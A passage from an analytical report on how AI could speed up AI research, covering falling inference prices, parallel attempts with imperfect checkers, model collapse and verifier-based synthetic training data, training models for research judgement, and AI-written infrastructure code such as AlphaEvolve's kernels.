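Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part that research is responsible for. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can run and which therefore leave little room for a markup, and divided out the falling price of hardware. What remained was about threefold a year. (An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, but it used prices per token, which flatter models that write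 at length.)

The threefold annual gain is the most relevant figure for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. A laboratory that keeps buying chips gains more, because chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Combined, the two gains multiply inference per dollar by about 4.5 each year.

However, all these figures are prices for an old capability, so cheaper inference by itself lets a laboratory run many more copies of last year's AI researcher. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. If running the best model on a benchmark cost \$100 last year, getting the same score might now cost \$10 to \$20, while running the new best model costs \$300 to \$1,800.

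The GPT-5.6 family is an unusually clear example of the choice between more AI researchers and better ones. Luna, one of its models, came out eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 at a fifth of the price per token (*From BERT to Frontier Agents*, 2026). On OpenAI's index of progress towards recursive self-improvement, Luna scored 41.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Sol, another model in the family, scored 57.9% and cost the same per token as GPT-5.5. For the price of one GPT-5.5 token, a customer could therefore buy five tokens from a model about as good at AI research, or one from a much better model.

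By the earlier formula for effective AI labour, five copies are equivalent to a gain of between 5 and 11 ECI points. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 is probably smaller, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* scores Sol at 162 and GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March.

 

This arithmetic favours the five copies, but the result deserves little trust. Luna scored below GPT-5.5 on three of the four individual research tests that OpenAI lists beside the index, and Sol's 16-point lead on the index suggests that the ECI may understate how much better Sol is at research.

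### Copies, speed and longer thought

The same chips can run more copies of an AI agent or run each copy faster. A larger batch lets a chip serve more agents, but each agent usually gets its tokens more slowly. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, therefore measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt while giving each one tokens at a required speed.

Suppose a project has ten steps that must follow one another, each with 3 hours of agent work and a 9-hour experiment. The project takes 120 hours. Doubling the agent's speed shortens it to 105 hours, and even a tenfold speed-up shortens it only to 93, because the experiments take as long as before. A second copy of the agent doesn't shorten the project, but it can work on another one at the same time if there are chips for its experiments.

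The laboratory could instead let the agent think for an extra hour before each experiment. The project then takes 130 hours, about 8% longer. If the extra thought raises the average gain from an experiment by more than 8%, the agent is a better researcher even after counting the lost time. When experiments are slow, thinking longer about each one adds little to the project's total time.

The best-known argument about cheap inference is that it allows more copies of a model to run. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that the number of models a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year. Three years of such progress in one year would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million. But if the stock of chips stays fixed, each worker has only a twenty-seventh as much compute for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent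 of 0.55 for labour, 27 times the labour makes algorithmic progress about 6 times as fast. If parallel copies count for only the square root of their number, as in the earlier illustration, progress is about 2.5 times as fast. 80,000 Hours adds that the new workers would be smarter, which may well matter more than their number.

### A hundred attempts at a 2% chance

Extra copies can also work on the same problem. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving it in one attempt. The chance that a hundred independent attempts include at least one success is

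$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

If the problem is to write a program that passes a set of tests, a computer can test all hundred attempts and keep one that works. This raises the success rate from 2% to 87%, so the hundred copies together perform like a much better programmer. If nobody can recognise a successful attempt, the laboratory has to pick at random, and its chance of success is still 2%.

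Most checkers are somewhere in between. Suppose one accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. From a hundred attempts it accepts, on average, 2 right answers and about 5 wrong ones, so a random pick from those it accepts is right 29% of the time. Making a thousand attempts doesn't raise that percentage, because the checker accepts ten times as many wrong answers as well as ten times as many right ones.

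Testing an idea in AI research often requires a training run. If the laboratory can do only 20 runs and picks ideas at random, it has a 33% chance of finding one that works, whether it starts with a hundred ideas or a thousand.

The attempts may also share a mistake. Suppose that on half of all problems the model starts from a false assumption and every attempt fails, while on the other half each attempt has a 4% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, but at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds only 49% of the time, and more attempts can't raise this above 50%. Voting would make this worse, since the copies would agree on the wrong answer.

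| Situation | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to recognise a success | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Perfect, cheap checker | 2% | 87% | almost 100% |
| Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | 2% | 29% | 29% |
| Perfect checker, but only 20 checks | 2% | 33% | 33% |
| Perfect, cheap checker, but a shared mistake on half the problems | 2% | 49% | 50% |

OpenAI's "ultra" setting, which coordinates four agents in parallel, hints at how far real agents' attempts are from being independent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it raised Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9%. If the tasks were equally hard and a perfect checker chose among four independent attempts, almost no failures would have remained. The comparison is loose, because the four agents divide up the work and some tasks are much harder than others, but four agents evidently still fail most of the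 tasks that one agent fails.

The cost of checking also determines how much cheaper inference is worth. Let $c$ be the cost of generating an idea, $v$ the cost of checking it, and $p$ the chance that it works. A laboratory that checks every idea pays, on average,

$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

for each success. Take $c = \$5$ and $p = 2\%$. If checking is free, a success costs \$250, and making inference ten times cheaper cuts that to \$25. If each check is a \$10,000 training run, a success costs \$500,250, and the same saving on inference cuts it by less than 0.05%.

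The laboratory would do better to spend more on thinking about each idea. If ten times as much thinking raised $p$ from 2% to 6%, a success would cost \$167,500, about a third of what it costs at 2%. Whether more thinking would have that effect is an open question, but when checks are expensive, inference matters almost entirely through its effect on $p$. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that AI will speed up work that is cheap to check, such as optimising inference, more than the design of new model architectures, which is expensive to check.

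### Trading training compute for inference compute

A laboratory can improve an answer by training a better model or by having the current model think for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson studied this tradeoff in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Gundlach and colleagues take from their work the relation that a model's size, and hence the cost of each token, grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a model trained with a hundred times the compute is about ten times as expensive to run. The values of $\gamma$ that Cunningham and colleagues draw from the same work imply that using ten times the training compute improves answers as much as using about 10 to 90 times the inference compute.

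Reasoning models made it much easier to use more compute on a single answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that, at a fixed inference cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as they did overall. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in competition mathematics and software engineering. They suggest this may be because those benchmarks gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make inference more expensive.

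Toby Ord argues, in a piece that Epoch AI examines, that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so the laboratory has to pay for more inference to get the benefit. Ord also estimates, from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, that matching the gain from 100 times the inference takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. In those charts, 100 times the inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference, so it would take four tenfold increases in training to match two in inference.

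Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already sometimes do, but doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. The charts behind it had few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. In a separate study of reinforcement learning, one algorithm's scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as another's. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's figure to about 100, so it is too uncertain to plan a budget around.

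A research laboratory has two more reasons to favour training. Training can enable a model to do tasks that the old model couldn't do with any amount of inference, which raises $p$ from zero, and the laboratory pays for it only once. If an extra \$9 million of training cut the cost of a task from \$100 to \$10, it would pay for itself after 100,000 tasks. A laboratory whose agents work all day could reach that number quickly, though for one very hard question it would be cheaper to run the existing model for longer.

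Small models complicate the choice. OpenAI advises developers that Luna and the mid-sized Terra, given more compute for each problem, can often perform about as well as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at a much lower cost. But *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compared fifteen combinations of model and reasoning effort in the GPT-5.6 family and found that, for every Terra setting, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher for no more money or matched its score for less.

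### Inference inside OpenAI

The share of research compute that OpenAI gives to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it must have been 1% or less at the start. By July it could have been, for example, 5% or 50%.

Over the same six months, OpenAI's internal use of agent tokens grew only about 22-fold. If both figures cover the same work, compute per token rose more than fourfold, which larger models or longer inputs could explain. But the figures may not cover the same work, since OpenAI's sales and finance teams also use agents. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

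By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than \$600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than \$7,000, or about \$1.75 million over 250 working days. More researchers were running four or more agents at once, and the number of experiments per experimenter reached a record, though OpenAI also had more compute. Most of this looks like buying more copies of AI researchers, but these figures don't show how much of the spending went on longer thought about which experiments to run.

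Epoch AI estimated in October that the value of this usage was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, far faster than any laboratory can add chips or cut the cost of inference. The growth has to slow soon, or inference will take chips away from experiments. Once inference and experiments compete heavily for chips, a laboratory may get the most from cheaper inference by keeping the number of agents the same and using the chips it saves for the training runs that test the agents' ideas.

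## Can models make better training data for their successors?

A laboratory can save the best solutions, notes and tools its agents write and train the next model on them. Genewein and colleagues call this data-driven self-improvement. It is attractive partly because models need more text every year than people can write, a problem known as the *data wall*.

Data generated by a model can improve its successor only if it contains something the model didn't already know or couldn't already do reliably. Better training data therefore looks less promising as a route to higher researcher quality than it did at first.

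### What models can make

| What the model makes | How it does so | Where new information can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Text | It writes new documents, or rewrites old ones more clearly | The original documents, or a human editor |
| Problems and solutions | It sets a problem and tries to solve it | A proof checker or a test suite |
| Reinforcement learning environments | It writes a program that presents a task, responds to actions and grades the result | Running the program |
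| Research predictions | It predicts which of two ideas will work better | The result of an experiment |

In every row, the laboratory can also have a model filter the output and discard the worst of it.

A model can pass its mistakes on to its successor through the training data it writes. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a certain training method always needs a small learning rate. If it writes a thousand textbook pages, many will repeat the mistake, and if it also filters the pages, it will keep the ones with the mistake. Its successor will then learn the same mistake. More generally, a student model that predicts its teacher's text perfectly is just a copy of the teacher. Model-written problems have a similar limit. According to *AutoGym* (2026), the tasks a model writes in a single pass often look complicated, but other models of about the same ability can solve them.

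A teacher model can still pass on more than its first answers. If it reasons for an hour and the student learns to reach the same conclusion in a minute, the student can start where the teacher stopped. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero searched for moves better than its first guess, learned to guess those moves, and then searched again from the better guesses. It also had a fully reliable measure of success, because the rules of the game determined who had won.

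### Model collapse

The best-known risk of training on model-made data is *model collapse*, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the last one's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation of every passage, fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process. When the later models were trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. At 20, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

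Rare material disappears first when models train on their predecessors' output. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about an unusual kind of bug, and each model copies the proportions in its training data exactly. If each model writes 10,000 documents and the next trains only on those, there is a 37% chance that none of the first model's documents mentions the bug, and then no later model can learn about it. By the fifth generation, the chance that the bug has disappeared from the training data is about 73%.

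The result of this experiment depends on throwing the old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

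Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear regression. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, generation $i$ contributes only about $1/i^2$ as much error as the first, because its data is a shrinking part of the total. The sum

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots$$

never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays below 1.65 times its starting value however long the process continues.

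*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues, however, that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. The two results are compatible, because an error that levels off at 1.65 times its starting value is still worse than the error from real data alone. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. They conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly rely on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare data is a real danger.

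Collapse probably won't stop models from training their successors, because no sensible laboratory deletes its human-written data. But making a successor better, rather than just not much worse, takes a source of new information.

### What a checker adds

That source can be a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects each piece of data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a verifier, the digits degenerated. When a verifier removed the bad images, the final digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The generator saw no real images after the first 500, so the extra information must have come from the verifier.

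The verifier's accuracy also limits how much the model can improve. Yi and colleagues prove, again for linear regression, that a model retrained in this way ends up with the verifier's estimates. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the model's estimate is 6 and the verifier's is 11. Filtering improves the model's estimate as it rises from 6 to 10, but the estimate then keeps rising and settles at 11. Unless the verifier is perfectly unbiased, the early gains level off and may partly reverse.

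A proof checker or Python interpreter has almost no bias of this kind because it applies fixed rules. Human reviewers and other models are more biased, so a laboratory can repeat the process for much longer in mathematics and programming than in essay writing, which they have to judge.

### The checked-solution loop

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 programming problems, each with a set of tests. Its current model solves 4,000 of them 90% of the time, another 4,000 only 10% of the time, and the remaining 2,000 just once in a thousand attempts. One round then works as follows:

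1. The model makes 16 attempts at every problem, 160,000 in all.
2. A computer runs the tests and discards every attempt that fails.
3. The laboratory keeps one correct solution per problem, so that the easy problems don't crowd out the others. It gets solutions to all the easy problems, about 3,260 of the middle ones and about 32 of the hardest.
4. The successor trains on these solutions.

Ignoring the choice of one solution per problem, the training data follows the distribution

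$$p_{\text{kept}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{s(x)},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the old model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, $c$ is 1 if the answer passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and $s(x)$ is the old model's success rate. On a problem with a 10% success rate, each correct answer is ten times as common in the training data as in the old model's output. An answer the old model would never give is still missing.

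The loop can still take the successor beyond its teacher, because what the successor learns from one problem may help with others. If practice on the middle problems raised its success rate on the hardest ones from 0.1% to, say, 2%, the next round would yield solutions to about 550 of them instead of 32. If practice on some problems didn't help with others, the loop would soon stop.

This can improve researcher quality. The old model needed ten attempts on average to solve a middle problem, and a test suite to identify the correct one. Choosing among many attempts at run time gives a similar benefit, but only when a checker is available. A successor that has learned the skill can use it on new problems that have no tests. If it writes a correct training script on the first attempt, it wastes fewer of its 20 runs in the fixed-experiment test.

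How much the model can learn from a verdict depends on the difficulty of the problem. When the success rate is $s$, a pass or fail carries on average

$$-s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits of information. This is a full bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, teaches it nothing.

Mistakes by the checker also do the most harm on the hardest problems. Suppose the tests let through 2% of wrong solutions. Among the solutions that pass, 99.8% are right for the easy problems and 85% for the middle ones, but only 5% for the hardest. The laboratory would then be training the next model mostly on wrong solutions to the problems where it had the most to learn. A model that writes its own tests therefore needs to write ones that let through very few wrong solutions.

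### Models that set their own problems

A laboratory that relies on people to write training problems will eventually run short of problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one model both set and solve the problems. In one type of task, the model writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program, and the model predicts the output. In another, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that produces that output. In the third, it works out the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

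Finding an input can be very hard even when setting the problem was easy. For example, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. A model can therefore set problems that it can't solve, and Python still supplies the right answer. The model gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is one minus its success rate, which favours problems that are hard but still possible.

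Zhao and colleagues had two versions of a model with 7 billion weights practise on coding problems they made themselves, and their average scores in mathematics rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Among the versions specialised for code, bigger models gained more overall, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion. The method, called "absolute zero", uses no human-written problems, but the name overstates its independence from human data because each model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text in pretraining.

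Learning from a checker's verdicts can improve a model on unfamiliar problems even when copying solutions does not. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems it hadn't been trained on. The original model scored 83%. It scored 82% after learning to imitate example solutions and 88% after reinforcement learning with the checker. A gain on unfamiliar problems is better evidence of quality than a higher score on the training task.

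### Models that build environments

Agents often work in many steps, so they need training environments that change as they act. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than \$1 billion a year on environments. Models can now build these environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent sets up the software, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement.

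The hard part is making environments that work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in websites that a model had built without thorough checks. An agent that fails an impossible task gets the same penalty as one that makes a mistake, so about half the tasks could teach it nothing useful. Training worked better after the environments were repaired and verified.

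In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model writes an environment's instructions, files, tests and reference solution together, and the environment enters the training pool only if the solution passes the tests. This proves that the task is possible, though not that the tests reject every wrong solution. A model can meet this requirement even for tasks it couldn't solve itself, by working backwards from a solution. For example, another system in the same survey has agents deliberately break working software, so a working version already exists even though the repair may be hard to find.

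*ReSyn* (2026) tested whether a model produces better training data by writing answers or by writing programs that check answers. Training with the checking programs worked better than training on the model's own solutions, with a relative improvement of 14%. This makes sense for puzzles such as sudoku, where a few lines of code can check a grid that the model couldn't fill in.

Liu and colleagues' SPADE goes further by training the model to design environments as well as solve them. For each environment, the model writes a hint. It then attempts the task with and without the hint, and its reward as a designer is the difference between the two scores. If it scores 0.7 with the hint and 0.2 without, the reward is 0.5. The model scores 0 both times on an impossible task and 1 both times on a trivial one, so the reward is 0 in either case. The model therefore learns to design tasks just beyond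 what it can solve without a hint, and the tasks get harder as it improves.

With a model of 30 billion weights, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best method using a fixed set of environments. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, code and reasoning, and SPADE had not trained on any of them. SPADE also gained 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of using software tools.

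Liu and colleagues found that supplying SPADE's designer with documents from a large pretraining collection was still critical. A model that invents tasks without outside information can't pose challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors. Human text therefore remains useful even after a model has trained on it, because the model can turn the same documents into tasks to practise.

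Very long tasks cause a further problem, because an agent that never finishes gets the same score on every attempt. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has the problem-setter explore the environment first and record checkpoints, so that the solver can get credit for partial progress. This would be useful for research tasks, where an agent may do five steps out of six correctly and still get no credit.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that some gains from data can happen only once. A laboratory can't remove the same bad documents from its pretraining text twice. Environments are more promising for sustained progress, because a laboratory can keep making them and a better model can help make better ones.

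### Narrow and broad capability

If checkable tasks are the easiest to turn into training data, models may improve much faster at those tasks than at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by dividing capability in two. *Narrow capability*, $C_1$, is what helps to improve algorithms, and *broad capability*, $C_2$, is what helps to produce goods and services in the wider economy. Algorithmic progress is self-sustaining if

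$$(1-\beta) + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1.$$

This condition doesn't require broad capability. A laboratory's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its models made little progress at running a business or caring for patients.

Broad capability accelerates as well only if better algorithms continue to improve it strongly enough. Suppose the left side of the condition is 1.1, so algorithmic progress speeds up. If each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the link from algorithms to broad capability by 0.2%, the total for broad capability is $1.1 - 0.2 = 0.9$, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. A shortage of good data on tasks that are hard to check could weaken the link like this.

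Research judgement helps to improve algorithms, so by this definition it belongs to narrow capability. But a computer usually can't check it easily, so in training it behaves more like broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues recognise this problem when they suggest that agents might keep improving algorithms on benchmarks without developing "vision" or "taste". If progress came to depend on that judgement, the narrow loop would weaken too.

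How easily a model can learn research judgement also depends on the kind of judgement a laboratory needs. A small experiment can show which of two learning rates works better, so a model can practise predicting the result much as it practises coding. Everyday judgement about experiments can probably be trained this way. Judgement about the direction of a field is probably harder to train, because no experiment of that size can show whether the whole field has been pursuing the wrong idea.

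### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Skills carry over unevenly even between checkable tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on four domains. Mathematics scores rose by about 20 points whichever domain the model was trained on, but logic and puzzle scores improved mainly after training on logic or puzzles. Perhaps the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and almost any reasoning practice helped it use what it knew.

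In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the step from checkable to open-ended tasks. They trained copies of the same 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 prompts each. One practised mathematics problems scored by an automatic checker. Another practised open-ended conversation scored by a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
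|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics raised the conversation score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but training on conversation raised it much more. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, drawn from many subjects, still scored only 30.3%. Surprisingly, training on conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did.

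These were small models, and conversational skill is very different from research judgement. Still, the experiment suggests that a laboratory shouldn't expect models to acquire judgement just from practising coding. It may have to train for judgement directly, by rewarding some measure of it.

The evidence from larger models is more encouraging but weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude models and human researchers make AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Training on checkable tasks may have contributed to the improvement, but so may greater model size, better pretraining data or training on research decisions.

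### Making research judgement checkable

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models directly to judge research ideas. They took ideas from published AI papers with known benchmark results and removed the results from the descriptions. A model then saw a research goal and two ideas and had to say which had scored higher. After training, a model with only 8 billion weights was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

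The earlier example of choosing 20 experiments from 1,000 proposals, 20 of them good, shows how much this could help. Suppose 77% accuracy roughly means approving 77% of the good ideas and 23% of the bad ones. The 20 experiments would then include about 1.3 good ideas on average, compared with 0.6 at 61% accuracy and 0.4 if the laboratory picked at random. The laboratory runs the same number of experiments in each case, so the gain comes entirely from choosing better ideas.

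The training data was also surprisingly small. Mule and colleagues got 10,619 training pairs from about 2,900 ideas, because each idea can appear in several comparisons. A large laboratory's archive of past experiments should therefore be big enough to train on, and it includes the failures that never become papers.

The main weakness is that the test was easier than choosing experiments in real research. Every idea had been good enough to publish, and Mule and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal results. Their model also learned to compare people's existing ideas, not to come up with new ones.

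Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to train both skills. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained a model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers published after the training period, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, so the model hadn't simply memorised famous papers. Tong and colleagues then used this model as a judge to train a second model to propose ideas, rewarding each idea for how often the judge preferred it to the others.

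The second model's ideas got better ratings for potential impact. But citations measure popularity as well as merit, and a paper can be popular because its topic is fashionable. If Yi and colleagues' result holds here too, a model trained for long enough against such a judge will propose whatever the judge predicts researchers will cite. A laboratory still has to run the experiments to find out whether those ideas work.

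## How much do better infrastructure code and chip design contribute?

A laboratory has a limited number of chips for testing its ideas, and its infrastructure code largely determines how many tests those chips can run in a day.

| Part | What it does | How an improvement gives more experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Decides which machine runs which job, and when | Fewer chips stand idle |
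| Kernels | Carry out the arithmetic on the chip | Each run finishes sooner |
| Data pipeline | Loads the training data and delivers it to the chips | Chips spend less time waiting |
| Experiment launcher | Turns a researcher's settings into running jobs and collects the results | People spend less time starting runs, and fewer runs start with the wrong settings |
| Failure recovery | Saves copies of the weights and restarts crashed runs | A crash wastes minutes instead of hours |

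Suppose a laboratory has 900 chips for experiments, which gives it 21,600 chip-hours a day. Each experiment needs 100 chip-hours, idle chips waste 10% of the total, and crashes waste another 10%. The laboratory completes about 173 experiments a day. Halving both kinds of waste raises this to about 194. If faster kernels also cut each experiment to 80 chip-hours, the laboratory completes 243 a day, about 40% more than the original 173.

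Better infrastructure code and chip design mainly let researchers run more experiments in the same time, without making them any better at choosing or interpreting those experiments. But some fixes also make every later experiment more informative. For example, a data pipeline that silently skips some documents can spoil a comparison between two training methods until someone repairs it.

AI agents already do some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. If a fault like that stopped every run in the example above, finding it two days sooner would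 save about 350 experiments.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a well-documented case of AI improving a laboratory's infrastructure. It is a coding agent that searches for better programs by a kind of artificial evolution. A fast Gemini model suggests many changes to a program, and a stronger one suggests fewer but deeper changes. Automatic evaluators run and score each new program. AlphaEvolve stores the best programs in a database and uses them to prompt the models for the next round.

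AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for scoring how well a machine suits a job, for use in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A bad match can leave a machine with free processors but no free memory, so no other job fits on it. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which in a fleet of a million chips would be like adding 7,000.

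Another result was a faster kernel for multiplying matrices, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model. A chip can't hold two large matrices in its fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the choice of tiles affects how often the chip has to wait for data. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found its tiling rule from running times alone, without information about the hardware. The rule made the kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

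Kernels suit this method because a computer can check everything that matters about them. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), a similar system, tests whether each new kernel compiles, whether it gives the same output as a reference program and how long it takes. The model receives the results and error messages before it tries again. These tests come close to the perfect checker that needs little compute, which made a hundred weak attempts valuable in the earlier inference example, so an agent can be very useful here without much research taste.

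Several results from 2026 are larger. A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that used to take people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. OpenAI had its models write kernels for Jalapeño, the company's first chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the AI-written versions of some parts of a model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts, though the figure doesn't apply to the whole model.

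The size of these gains probably depends as much on the starting code as on the agent. Google's engineers had strong reasons to tune Gemini's most important kernel before AlphaEvolve worked on it, whereas Jalapeño was a new chip that its experts had had only months to learn to program.

### Two ceilings

The gap between 23% and 1% is Amdahl's law at work. If a kernel takes up a share $p$ of the training time, making it 1.23 times as fast saves

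$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,p.$$

Since the saving was 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only 5%. The team had also chosen its target well. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, one of its researchers said they look for critical pieces where a speed-up has as much impact as possible.

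The other limit comes from the chip, which can do only so many operations a second. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, so its speed can at most double. If Gemini's kernel had been at 50%, perfecting it would have saved about 2.7% of the training time.

Anthropic runs a test on every new model that produces speed-ups which seem to conflict with these ceilings, but it warns that they don't translate into the same speed-up for real training. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing what it computes. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic also warns that the result depends heavily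 on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that uses 1% of a chip's capacity can become a hundred times as fast, while code that uses half of it can only double in speed. The rise from 3 to 52 is therefore good evidence that the models got better at this kind of engineering, but little evidence of how much faster a well-tuned training run could go.

A laboratory can get past the second ceiling by finding an algorithm that needs less arithmetic. That would be an improvement in algorithms rather than infrastructure, and algorithms have become orders of magnitude more efficient.

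### Growth spurts

Ceilings like these can cause the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, where AI improves only the second of two processes that training needs. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes and their compute costs add up, the overall efficiency $A$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, 10 for the first process and 90 for the second. Each time AI halves the cost of the second process, the total falls, but by less than the time before:

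| Cost of the first process | Cost of the second process | Total | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | |
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 times |

The total can never fall below 10, so training can become at most ten times as efficient unless somebody improves the first process.

Progress can still speed up for a while. Let $w$ be the second process's share of the compute, and let $a$ be the strength the AI loop would have if the second process used all of it. With $\beta$, as before, for how quickly ideas get harder to find, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

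$$(1-\beta) + a\,w - (1-w) > 1.$$

The share $w$ weakens the AI loop, because improving a small part of training does little for the next model's capability. It also appears in the term $-(1-w)$, because the share shrinks as the second process improves, so each further improvement has less effect.

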